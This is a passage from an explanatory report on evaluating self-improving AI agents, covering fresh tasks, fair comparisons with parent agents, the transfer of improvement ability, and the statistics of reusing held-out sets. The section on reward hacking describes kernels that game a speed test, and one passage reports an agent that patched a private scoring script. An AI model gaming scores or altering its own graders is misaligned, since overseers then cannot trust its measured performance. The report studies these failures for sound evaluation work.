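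Wang and colleagues also asked three AI judges to rate 34 RSI-Exam tasks. On resistance to shortcuts, these tasks averaged 3.92 out of 5, against 4.67 for RSI-Forge. The comparison deserves some caution because the researchers were comparing their own benchmark with another. Human experts also gave the same RSI-Forge tasks only 4.09, so the AI judges may be too generous on this question.

### When an agent finds a published solution

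Suppose the accounting company's agent traces a bug to a public date library, finds the library's own fix on the web and applies it. A human engineer who did this would have done the job well, because reinventing the fix would waste time. It takes skill to search for a solution, recognise the right one and adapt it to another program. A test without web access does not measure that skill, and few users would choose that restriction for their own agents.

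If an agent succeeds by finding a published fix, someone else did the hardest part, and the agent may not know how to handle a bug that nobody has fixed. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench, where every task comes from an issue that a person has already resolved. With open web access, an agent could get a high score there without being able to diagnose anything.

Whether the agent should be allowed to use a published fix depends on the ability that the company claims. If the company claims that the agent can keep the invoicing program running, the agent should be free to use the fix like any other ordinary resource. If it claims that the agent can diagnose new faults or do original research, success with the fix is no evidence for the claim, because a human did that work. The agent should not have access to a benchmark's answer key under either claim, because a real job does not come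 with one.

Copying a fix from the web does not count as a rescue. Someone wrote the fix before the run began, so the agent may have worked entirely alone. But the task then measures a different ability, so the company can report separately on tasks that had a published solution. If the agent fixes 31 of 40 bugs, including all 12 with a fix on the web, it scores 31 out of 40 for maintenance and, leaving out those 12, 19 out of 28 for diagnosis. The parent's results need the same split, since self-improvement may only have made the agent better at searching.

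## Comparing the improved agent with its parent

With new tasks and a sealed grader, the accounting company could run its improved agent and the parent on the same forty bugs and find that the improved agent fixed 31 and the parent fixed 19. That gap would not show that the agent's changes to itself caused it, because a newer language model, a larger budget or luck could produce the same result. Researchers rule out each of these explanations by making the two agents equal in that respect.

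### Making everything else equal

A change of model is the easiest alternative explanation for a higher score to rule out. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same minimal harness, with only a shell tool, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It solved 75.3% of them with GPT-5.4 and 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini. This 15.9-point difference is nearly as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole gain on the full Polyglot benchmark, so a company that upgraded its model halfway through the month would learn little from comparing the agent before and after. Both agents need the same model with the same settings. Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, so running both agents during the same days is safer than reusing an old score for the parent.

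Luck is harder to remove. The same harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one of the study's comparisons and 56.9% in another, even though the agent had not changed and each figure averages two runs. Testing both agents on the same tasks prevents one from getting easier bugs. Using the same random seeds also gives them the same starting states and random draws, at least until they first act differently.

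Besides the risk of leaked answers, another reason to freeze the agent is to make sure all its results come from the same version. If it keeps revising itself during the test, its result on the fortieth bug belongs to a later version than its result on the first. Developers should also name the version they will test before they see any results. An intermediate version of AIDE², Weco AI's self-improving research agent, did slightly better than the final one on two of four outside benchmarks. If the company had picked the best version for each benchmark afterwards, it would have reported a set of scores that no single version achieved.

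The report of the comparison needs to state whether the budget is set in dollars, steps or hours, because these are not interchangeable. The final AIDE² agent sends much shorter prompts than its parent, so the same five dollars can pay for more steps. Those savings count as part of the improvement under a dollar cap but not under a step cap.

These controls test the finished agent but don't show which part of the loop produced it. To find out, researchers remove one part at a time. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran one version of their system with the improving component kept in its original form and another without the archive of earlier agents. If the version with the fixed component had gained just as much, the gains could not have come from changes to how the system improves itself.

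### A parent with extra attempts

Giving both agents equal budgets in the test doesn't account for the attempts the loop made beforehand. A loop attempts its tuning tasks repeatedly to choose among versions, and an unchanged agent might have solved just as many tasks with the same number of attempts. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving every method five attempts per task.

Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the unchanged harness and keeps one. Sequential refinement also keeps the harness unchanged, but starts each new attempt from a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution, for which the researchers used AHE, takes five rounds to revise one harness for all tasks. Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. The table gives average success rates over three models.

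| Method | Without the official tests: final answer correct | With the official tests: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, unchanged harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The right-hand column overstates how well every method would do in practice, because someone with a new bug has no official tests to pick out the successful attempt. The comparison among the four is still fair, since all of them had the same tests. Five attempts with an unchanged harness solved more tasks than five attempts with an evolving one. The three-point gap is too close to ordinary variation to show that evolution did harm, but it gives no sign that evolution helped.

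Retrying a task produces nothing that helps with the next one, so harness evolution could still be worthwhile if the new harness worked better on fresh tasks. Wang and colleagues tuned the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate across models was 63.2% both before and after. Individual models changed by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points, which is at most about one success in 68 attempts. A test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, and AHE did gain on fresh tasks in SEAGym. Together, the two results suggest that the benefit depends on the benchmark and the model.

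On long games, the comparison with retrying had the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols, and with notes alone it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could also write a program to compare the symbols, it cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

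This is good evidence that revising a harness can beat retrying, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the agent was scored on the same game it used to revise its harness. Both methods were limited to 2,000 game moves, but reasoning and tool calls didn't count toward that limit, so the agents that wrote tools may have used many more tokens. On five EdgeBench games, where both methods had 12 hours, the gains were smaller. Scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

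Whether to count the loop's repair attempts against the improved agent depends on how much work the agent will do. Suppose the accounting company's loop used 3,000 attempts. If the parent were given the same number for the next forty bugs, it would have 75 extra attempts at each and might well catch up. Over 30,000 bugs, it would have only one extra attempt for every ten bugs, so even a small lasting improvement would be more useful.

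### AIDE² and the human-built baseline

A parent can also be too weak to make a good baseline. AIDE² started from a pared-down version of Weco AI's earlier research agent, so an improved agent might only regain what any competent engineer would have added. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also compared the improved agent with a production agent that the company's staff had developed over two years.

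AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a measurable goal, edits the program, sees a public score and continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It then hands in one solution, which the system scores on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

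where x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a hands in for task t and rₜ is the private score for that task. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems of the kind found in programming contests, and improvements to the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the current best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if its grade is higher. The private scores affected these decisions. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score.

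The outer agent was the human-built production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under revision ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The improving agent was thus not strictly rewriting itself, though the two share most of their design. Some of the gain may come from what a stronger model already knew about building research agents. (The company also tried a discovered agent in the outer role, with inconclusive results.)

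The run of 99 proposals took eight days and accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. These raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent on the same tasks. The comparison favours the loop because 0.778 is the best grade among up to a hundred versions, while the human-built agent was not selected that way. The accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven could have been accepted by luck. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

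The parent agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and sent the model its complete history each time. The final agent divided its effort among five drafting strategies, and every five steps it continued the best solution under a different strategy. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which by the end of a run made prompts about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

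### Results on four outside benchmarks

ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in which agents improve research code. These three benchmarks resemble the selection tasks but include none of them. The fourth test uses WeatherBench 2, a collection of weather data and forecasting measures. Within each benchmark, every agent had the same model and the same main budget. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

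| Benchmark | Tasks × seeds | Budget per run | Starting agent | Agent at step 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 × 10 | $5 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 × 3 | $5 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 18 × 3 | 100 steps | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
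| WeatherBench 2 | 1 × 3 | $15 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat its parent on all four, and on the first three the gap is more than three times its standard error. The FML-Bench gain is especially useful because both agents had 100 steps, so the final agent could not have won by being allowed more steps. However, five of the parent's 54 FML-Bench runs ended early because its growing history no longer fitted into the model's input.

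The evidence that the final agent is better than the human-built agent is weaker. The two tied on FML-Bench and were about one standard error apart on MLE-Bench. The final agent won clearly on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent scored slightly below the pared-down parent on that benchmark, so it was not a strong baseline for that kind of work. The evidence that the human-built agent is strong comes from FML-Bench, where it outscored six other research agents, mostly by small margins. The fairest reading is that eight days of automated search produced an agent that matched the result of two years of human engineering on two benchmarks and beat it on a third.

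### The weather task

Srikanth and colleagues describe only the weather task as out of distribution. No selection task involved weather or physics. The agent edits the core of a physics-based forecasting program, and the score measures how much the forecasts improve over the original program's. The score covers four quantities, including temperature and air pressure, at 1 to 15 days ahead.

On all three seeds, the agents from steps 47 and 85 made the same kind of changes to the program's numerical methods and reached nearly the same score. The starting agent and the human-built agent found a comparable solution on at most one seed. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single task. Even if all three final-agent runs had beaten all three parent runs, that order would occur by chance one time in twenty. The step 85 agent also descends from the step 47 agent, so their successes are not independent.

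The weather task was on a new subject, but the agent still had to edit a program repeatedly to raise a score, as in the selection tasks. The result supports a claim that the agent has become better at optimising code in unfamiliar subjects. It provides little evidence about how the agent would perform in research that has no score to optimise.

Giving the parent extra attempts would have been informative here too. The human-built agent's mean and standard error are consistent with one run scoring about 0.79 and two scoring about 0.21. If those were its scores, its best run would have matched the final agent, and the final agent's advantage would be finding the solution every time. That reliability is valuable, but it is different from finding a solution that the other agent cannot reach.

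Weco AI also built the improved agent and the human-built baseline, and it ran the tests. The company published several findings that do not help its case, including the human-built agent's poor result on ALE-Bench, but it chose the benchmarks and how to turn the weather data into a task. A second group could resolve much of the doubt by testing the frozen agents on several unfamiliar subjects it chooses itself.

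### Reward hacking and the broken scoring script

An agent selected for its score might also have learned *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To test for this, Srikanth and colleagues had each agent try to speed up kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations on a graphics processor. They measured each kernel's speed in an isolated test, then used the kernel in the training of real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in the isolated test but then either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup.

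The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 39% (15) at step 47 and 32% (12) for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39% (15). The fall from 21 cases to 12 is substantial, but the final agent had only three fewer than the human-built one. The measure also does not separate kernels that exploit the speed test from honest attempts that work badly in training. An agent that produced fewer speedups of any kind would also have fewer chances to count as a hacker.

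The lower rate of reward hacking is a plausible consequence of the design, and less surprising than the company suggests by calling it "emergent". No selection task involved kernels, and the grade did not measure reward hacking, but the loop rejected rewrites that raised the public score without raising the private one, which is close to selecting against reward hacking. The final agent's prompts also contain a reminder that private data will determine the score and that robust solutions are preferable.

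One of the final agent's changes affected the grader. The private scoring script for one selection task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The agent added a patch that kept one failure from affecting the other cases, and described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it instead.

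The repair was probably harmless, but it spoils part of the comparison on the selection tasks. A parent whose solution failed one case would lose credit for all the others, while a patched agent with the same solution would keep that credit. Some of the rise in the grade could therefore come from the change in scoring rather than better work. Repairing the script for every agent and regrading the parent would fix this, but the company reports no such regrade. The problem should not affect the outside benchmarks, which have their own scoring. The repair also shows that the agent's code could change a private score, which a sealed grader is supposed to prevent.

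### A paired test with 48 seeds

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) made a narrower claim and tested it much more heavily. The agent is a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, that carries out household tasks, such as cooling a lettuce and putting it on a countertop, in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. It improves by editing its own weights between stretches of work, in periods the researchers call nights.

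On the night that produced the only lasting change, the agent read the record of 128 practice tasks. It found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had achieved nothing, because its reply reached the limit of 512 tokens before naming an action. It then compared its internal states during short and overlong replies, and took the difference as a direction u. Finally it changed one of the network's 1,184 tensors (blocks of weights), W, as follows:

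W ← W + 10uuᵀW

The edit multiplies the part of one layer's output that lies along u by eleven and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent compared edited and unedited copies of itself in 13 tests. It kept the edit after a final check on 256 practice tasks it had not been able to use before. On the other three nights, it withdrew every edit.

For the final test, the researchers ran the edited and original agents on the same held-out tasks, with 48 new seeds per task and thousands of episodes per agent. The random seed for each reply depended only on the task, the repetition and the step, so the two agents behaved identically until the edit first made a difference. The original agent completed 41.6% of its episodes and the edited agent 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. In rooms that had never appeared during practice, the gain was 4.4 points.

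In 15.5% of the pairs, the edited agent succeeded and the original failed, while in 11.9% the original succeeded and the edited agent failed. The two agents' outcomes therefore differed in more than a quarter of the pairs, but the net gain was only one extra success in about 28 episodes. So many seeds were necessary because three per task would have had little chance of revealing this gain reliably.

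Fan and colleagues fixed the tasks, the seeds and the statistical test for task completion before running any of these episodes, which prevents researchers from trying several measures and reporting the one that looks best. The team added four more measures while the episodes were running, but before anyone had read the results. All four improved as well. The improved agent wasted 39.5% of its steps, compared with 45.9% for its parent. It also used about 8% fewer tokens per episode, so it did not outperform its parent by using more tokens.

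The researchers fixed the plan for the larger test in advance, but only after an earlier test of the same edit with eight seeds per task. They used the earlier test to decide on 48 seeds and to set the cutoff for one of the added measures, completion within 40 steps. They therefore knew something about the edit's effect when they planned the larger test. Because that test used new seeds, its completion result is still far stronger evidence than a second look at the old data would be.

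The experiment also doesn't compare the agent with a simple human-made fix. An engineer who saw that nearly half of the replies ran out of space might raise the limit or add a line to the prompt asking for brevity. Fan and colleagues argue that fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged add overhead at every step. That is true of a longer limit, but one extra line in the prompt would add very little. Their test shows that the agent beats its parent under a tight limit, but not whether it would beat a parent given that extra line.

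People also contributed to the loop's success. During the first night, the agent typically compared versions on 16 tasks at a time and found nothing. Before the next night, the researchers changed the rules to require at least 64 tasks for any comparison on short episodes, a change they disclosed. The agent then produced the edit that night. The two nights therefore differed in their rules as well as in what the agent did.

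### Changing the benchmark or the model on purpose

Once the comparison is fair, researchers can change one condition and see whether the gain survives. *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes such transfer tests across benchmarks and across models. When the benchmark changes, it helps to also compare against an agent tuned directly on the new benchmark. On Polyglot, the agent tuned on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points, or 89% of the 16.5 points gained by direct tuning. The agent tuned on Polyglot achieved only 15% of the gain from direct tuning on SWE-bench.

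Repairing real projects may teach an agent more than solving exercises does. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because selection favors lucky scores, which inflates the direct gain on SWE-bench more than the gain on Polyglot. A fair comparison would use SWE-bench tasks that neither agent had seen.

When the model changes, the parent must switch to the new model too, or gains from the model will look like gains from the harness. Srikanth and colleagues did this for AIDE², whose loop had evaluated its agents only with Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran the starting and final agents with two stronger models, and raised the budget to $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better than the starting agent with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 1858, above the starting agent's 1796 with the far more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller,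 and with Claude Fable 5 the two agents were within one standard error of each other. A better harness may matter less when the model can do the work without it, so a company that upgrades its model should run the comparison again.

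## Whether the ability to improve also transfers

The comparisons so far test how well a finished agent does its tasks. Developers often also claim that the agent has become better at improving agents, so that later rounds will bring larger or faster gains. To test that claim, researchers have to give the agent another agent to improve and measure how much that second agent improves.

### Solving better and improving better

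Suppose the accounting company's loop adds a checklist of common ledger errors to its agent's prompt. The agent then fixes more bugs, including new ones. But the checklist doesn't help the agent read the records of failed runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite its own harness. A better file editor would help with both bug fixing and self-improvement, because rewriting a harness is also programming.

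The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this overlap between solving and improving. Zhang and colleagues point out that the overlap disappears outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. They propose the *hyperagent*, a single program that can edit both of its parts. The task agent does the tasks, and the improver (they call it the meta agent) rewrites the program.

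In the domains used for tuning, letting the improver change too, instead of keeping it in its original form, raised the median test score from 0.0 to 0.710 on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and from 0.213 to 0.372 on a robotics task. These results don't show that the improver had learned anything general, because it might have learned only how to improve paper reviewers and robot trainers.

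### The HyperAgents transfer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ability to improve transfers by moving hyperagents to a domain they had never worked in. The hyperagents came from five runs of 100 steps, each covering both paper review and robotics. In the robotics task, the agent writes a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns to walk.

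The new domain was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades. The researchers had reserved this domain for the transfer test, so it had no influence on the earlier runs.

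They took one hyperagent from each run. The highest scorer was not necessarily the best choice, because a good paper reviewer may be a poor improver. They instead chose the agent whose descendants had gained the most:

G(i) = (1/|D(i)|) Σⱼ (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^dist(i,j)

Here α is an agent's score in the original domains, D(i) is the set of agent i's descendants, and dist(i,j) is the number of rewrites between agent i and descendant j. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, its two children score 0.50 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.60. Their gains over the original agent of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 count as 0.060, 0.030 and 0.072, which average 0.054. Later gains count for less because they depend less on the original agent. The rule favours low scorers, whose descendants have more room to improve, but it uses no results from maths grading.

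The researchers then kept the improver fixed by restoring it to its starting version at every step, so it could rewrite the task agent but not build on changes to itself. Without this control, the result of a run would reflect both how good the improver was at the start and how much it learned after that.

Their measure, *improvement@k*, is the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best one produced in k steps. They used 100 validation tasks to pick the best agent and measured its gain on 100 separate test tasks. The table gives the median gain over five runs with k = 50. The 95% intervals come from resampling, and with only five runs, each interval spans the lowest run to the highest.

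| Starting agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, trained in the other domains | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |
| Hyperagent, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Hyperagent, only the task agent trained | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Hyperagent, only the improver trained | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Hyperagent, both parts trained | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

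All five runs with a fully trained hyperagent beat all five with an untrained one. If training made no difference, this would happen about once in 252 tries.

The results also separate the ability to do a task from the ability to improve. The trained hyperagents scored zero at grading before their first step, yet they contained improvers that could produce a competent grader. The Darwin Gödel Machine agents came from the runs with hand-customised instructions, which had done well on paper review and robotics, but they could not improve a maths grader.

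To make the partly trained hyperagents in the table, the researchers sorted each hyperagent's accumulated code changes by file and kept only the changes to one part. The trained improver alone produced nearly the whole gain. The trained task agent alone usually produced little of it, although one run reached 0.560.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools the improvers had built for themselves, such as a record of scores across versions and a memory of the effects of earlier changes. One memory entry noted that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers and fallen to 52% accuracy after an earlier edit made the reviewer too lenient. The improver then added explicit grounds for rejection to the prompt. Such bookkeeping would be useful in almost any domain, but the explanation comes from reading the code. The researchers did not remove the tools one at a time to see which mattered.

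### How large the transferred advantage is

The 0.630 overstates the gain in grading ability because, as in paper review, part of the gain came from learning the required answer format. The untrained improver usually failed to do even that. It was a very weak baseline, with a one-sentence prompt telling it to modify any part of the code. A few more lines of instructions from an engineer might have closed much of the gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine would also have been a stronger baseline if the researchers had rewritten its instructions for maths grading, as they did for paper review.

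Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. After 200 steps with a transferred improver, accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the 100 test tasks, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the tuning tasks. These gains are far smaller than 0.630. The experiment also had no matching run with an untrained improver, so it's unclear how much the transfer contributed to them.

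The amount of work done in fifty steps can also vary, because an evolved improver may call the language model more often within a step, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues note that it could run an entire evolutionary search inside one step, and they suggest that future work compare methods at equal cost.

Maths grading also resembles paper review, because in both the agent reads a long text and returns one label from a short list. After a paper reviewer accepted 99% of submissions, one improver learned to check whether a single label dominated the answers. That check would be just as useful for a maths grader, but not for an agent that repairs software.

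The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test, in which the researchers let both trained and untrained hyperagents rewrite their improvers as well as their task agents for 200 steps. The trained ones reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720) and the untrained ones 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), and the difference was not statistically significant. Training in the other domains therefore seems to have given the hyperagents a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the level they could eventually reach.

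### AIDE²'s ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent discovered by AIDE² could run the outer loop better than the agent that discovered it. They call this the *ignition test*. They think a self-improved agent should take over the outer loop only if it passes, because self-improvement can accelerate only if new agents are better at producing further improvements.

The test had two arms, both of which tried to improve the agent that the main run had accepted at step 47. In one arm, a copy of that agent did the rewriting. In the other, the human-built production agent did it, as in the main run. Each arm ran for 50 steps on each of three seeds.

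The mean final grade was 0.780 with the step 47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Runs with the step 47 agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps and runs with the human-built agent after about 40, which might mean that the step 47 agent was faster. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, because final grades varied between seeds and each arm had only three. Chance affects both the search for a solution and the grading of a rewrite, and if a bad rewrite gets a high grade by chance, every later rewrite builds on it. They conclude only that the step 47 agent was not obviously worse at the job.

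Three features of the design would limit the conclusion even with more seeds. First, the main run also ended at 0.778, so all these runs may have been approaching a ceiling on the selection tasks, where final grades could no longer separate good improvers from very good ones. Speed might be a better measure, if the researchers chose it before seeing the curves. Second, the researchers compared the self-improved agent with the human-built agent rather than the pared-down parent, so the test cannot show whether self-improvement made the agent a better improver than it was at the start. Third, both arms used the original selection tasks, so the test did not examine transfer to a new domain.

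A decisive version would need more seeds, and Srikanth and colleagues would also want to test each seed's final agent on the outside benchmarks. They call this prohibitively costly but give no price. Their published limits allow a rough estimate:

- **Outside tests.** The spending caps on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 add up to $875 for each final agent. FML-Bench adds 54 runs with a limit on steps instead of dollars.
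- **Outer-loop runs.** The main run took eight days for about 100 steps, so a 50-step run would take about four. If final grades within an arm had a standard deviation of 0.01, each arm would need about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. That makes 32 runs and 128 days of running time. Parallel runs would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill.

To detect a difference as small as the observed 0.002 under the same assumption, each arm would need nearly 400 runs.

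### Improvers that did not change themselves

An agent that is allowed to rewrite its improver may not do so. Xu and colleagues examined the 915 changes that remained at the end of the runs in SelfImprove-Bench's main experiment. Of these, 87.9% altered prompts or memory and 12.1% altered the rest of the harness. None altered the improver or the process of improvement.

This finding is most informative for HyperAgents, which accounted for 345 of the 915 changes and was allowed to edit its whole repository. The benchmark's feedback may partly explain the finding, because it scores a proposed change on the game the agent has just played, whereas a better improver helps only in later rounds. The count leaves out any changes to the improver that an agent made and later dropped.

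In a follow-up on the card game Combat, Xu and colleagues applied HyperAgents' method to an existing harness, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed the improver to change itself. They ran this version, HyperDSH, with three models. The table shows scores on new games of medium difficulty for HyperDSH, a version with a fixed improver, and HyperAgents from the main experiment.

| Agent | Surviving changes to the improver | Score |
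|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, unimproved | none | 0.751 |
| HyperDSH, DeepSeek, fixed improver | 0 of 27 | 1.207 |
| HyperDSH, DeepSeek | 15 of 37 | 1.326 |
| HyperDSH, GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 44 | 1.274 |
| HyperDSH, Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 31 | 0.941 |
| HyperAgents, main experiment | 0 of 80 | 1.433 |

Explicit permission clearly changed what the agents edited, but it is less certain whether it made them better. In the fairest comparison, between the two DeepSeek versions, the one that could change its improver scored 0.119 higher. The one with a fixed improver still achieved 79% of the other's gain over the original harness. This is a single comparison on one game, without error bars.

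The remaining rows show no sign that changing the improver more leads to higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 made the largest share of such changes and had the lowest score of the improved agents, while HyperAgents kept none and had the highest. However, these agents also differed in their models or starting harnesses. None of the three versions with a changeable improver kept any changes to the harness code, whereas such changes made up more than half of HyperAgents' surviving changes on Combat. Work on the improver may therefore have reduced direct work on the game.

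### What "recursive" can mean on this evidence

AIDE² is recursive in that each rewrite builds on the last accepted agent. But the human-built agent wrote every revision in the main run, so the gains on outside benchmarks are not evidence that the rewritten agents are better at improving agents.

The HyperAgents experiment supports the stronger claim that a loop can produce an improver that works better than the original in a domain the loop never used. The evidence is good, but only for one new domain and a weak starting improver. The experiment does not show that each generation improves agents faster than the last, because it compares only untrained and trained improvers. To show acceleration, researchers would need to give improvers from several successive generations the same starting agent and budget, and find that the increases between generations were growing.

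Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred steps. Their system could not change its language model, tasks or evaluator. In the main experiments, it also could not change its rule for choosing which agents to modify. When the researchers let agents rewrite that rule, the median test score across the two original domains was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

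If the accounting company wants to claim that its agent is getting better at improving agents, it needs to test the original and current improvers on another job, because a higher score for fixing bugs would not show this. It could give each improver the same simple agent for drafting tax letters, with the same model and budget, and compare the letter-writing agents they produce.

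## How many fresh tasks are needed, and how often they can be reused

Suppose the accounting company gives its improved agent one new bug, and the agent fixes it without help. The company knows that the agent can fix that bug, but it knows very little about how often the agent would fix others. Even an agent that fixes only one bug in twenty would pass this test 5% of the time.

### From one success to a success rate

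Let p be the agent's true success rate. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in n tasks is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Tasks, all solved | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

An agent that solves ten tasks out of ten may therefore still fail a quarter of the time. To support a claim of a 95% success rate, the company needs 59 tasks if the agent solves them all, but 93 if it fails one. If the agent solves 31 of 40 tasks, the lower bound on its success rate is about 64%.

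Related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. If the forty bugs come in eight groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 13 independent bugs. Running the agent on one bug ten times with different seeds shows how reliably it fixes that bug, but the ten runs still count as only one bug in the sample.

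### Counting only the tasks where the agents differ

When the improved agent and its parent run on the same tasks, with the same budget and seeds, only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help show which is better.

Suppose the improved agent solves 12 tasks that its parent fails, and the parent solves 3 that the improved agent fails. If the two were equally good, each of those 15 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. The paired sign test therefore uses the chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin, which is 576/32,768, or 0.018. The company must decide beforehand how to count runs that had human help, because if counting them as failures removed three of the 12 successes, the result would be 9 to 3 and the probability 0.073.

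Reports should give each agent's result on every task, because the two totals alone are not enough for this test. If the improved agent fixes 31 of 40 bugs and the parent fixes 19, the bugs that only one agent fixed could split 12 to 0 or 21 to 9 in the improved agent's favor. If the agents were equally good, the probability of a split at least that favorable to the improved agent would be 0.0002 in the first case and 0.021 in the second.

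The number of tasks needed depends mainly on the size of the gain. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% level. If the gain is 20 percentage points and the agents differ on 30% of tasks, it needs about 50 tasks. If the gain is 5 points and they differ on 20%, it needs about 500.

### How a held-out set stops being fresh

These calculations apply to one comparison on tasks that influenced neither agent. A company that has written 500 new bugs will want to reuse them, but reuse risks a *false promotion*, which means adopting a version that is no better than the one it replaces. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three causes.

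The simplest source of error is choosing the candidate with the best score, which rewards luck even when all the candidates are equally good. Repeated testing also causes errors. If twenty useless changes are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Both problems would occur even if every round used new tasks.

The third cause arises only when the tasks stay the same, because the loop uses earlier results to decide what to propose next. In an extreme example, an agent guesses at random on 1,000 yes/no questions in 500 separate attempts. If it simply keeps its best attempt, it will score about 55%. If it instead reverses all the answers in every attempt that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote over the 500 attempts, it will score about 71%, because each score contains a little information about the answers and the vote combines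 it. The agent would still get only half of any new questions right.

According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if researchers choose k models without looking at the scores, the error in the estimates grows in proportion to √(log(k)/n), where n is the number of test examples. If they choose each model based on earlier scores, the guarantee on that error becomes exponentially worse in k and is worthless once k reaches n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that held-out data can still be reused safely if a procedure limits what analysts learn from it.

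### REUSE and its error budget

Sun and colleagues apply that idea to self-improving agents. Their method, REUSE, lets a loop make all its promotion decisions with one evaluation set, a random sample of the work that the agent is meant to do. Each round has four steps:

1. A proposer, such as a language model, suggests K changes to the current agent. It can use separate development data and the record of past decisions.
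2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current agent on the same evaluation tasks and applies the sign test.
3. If any candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain.
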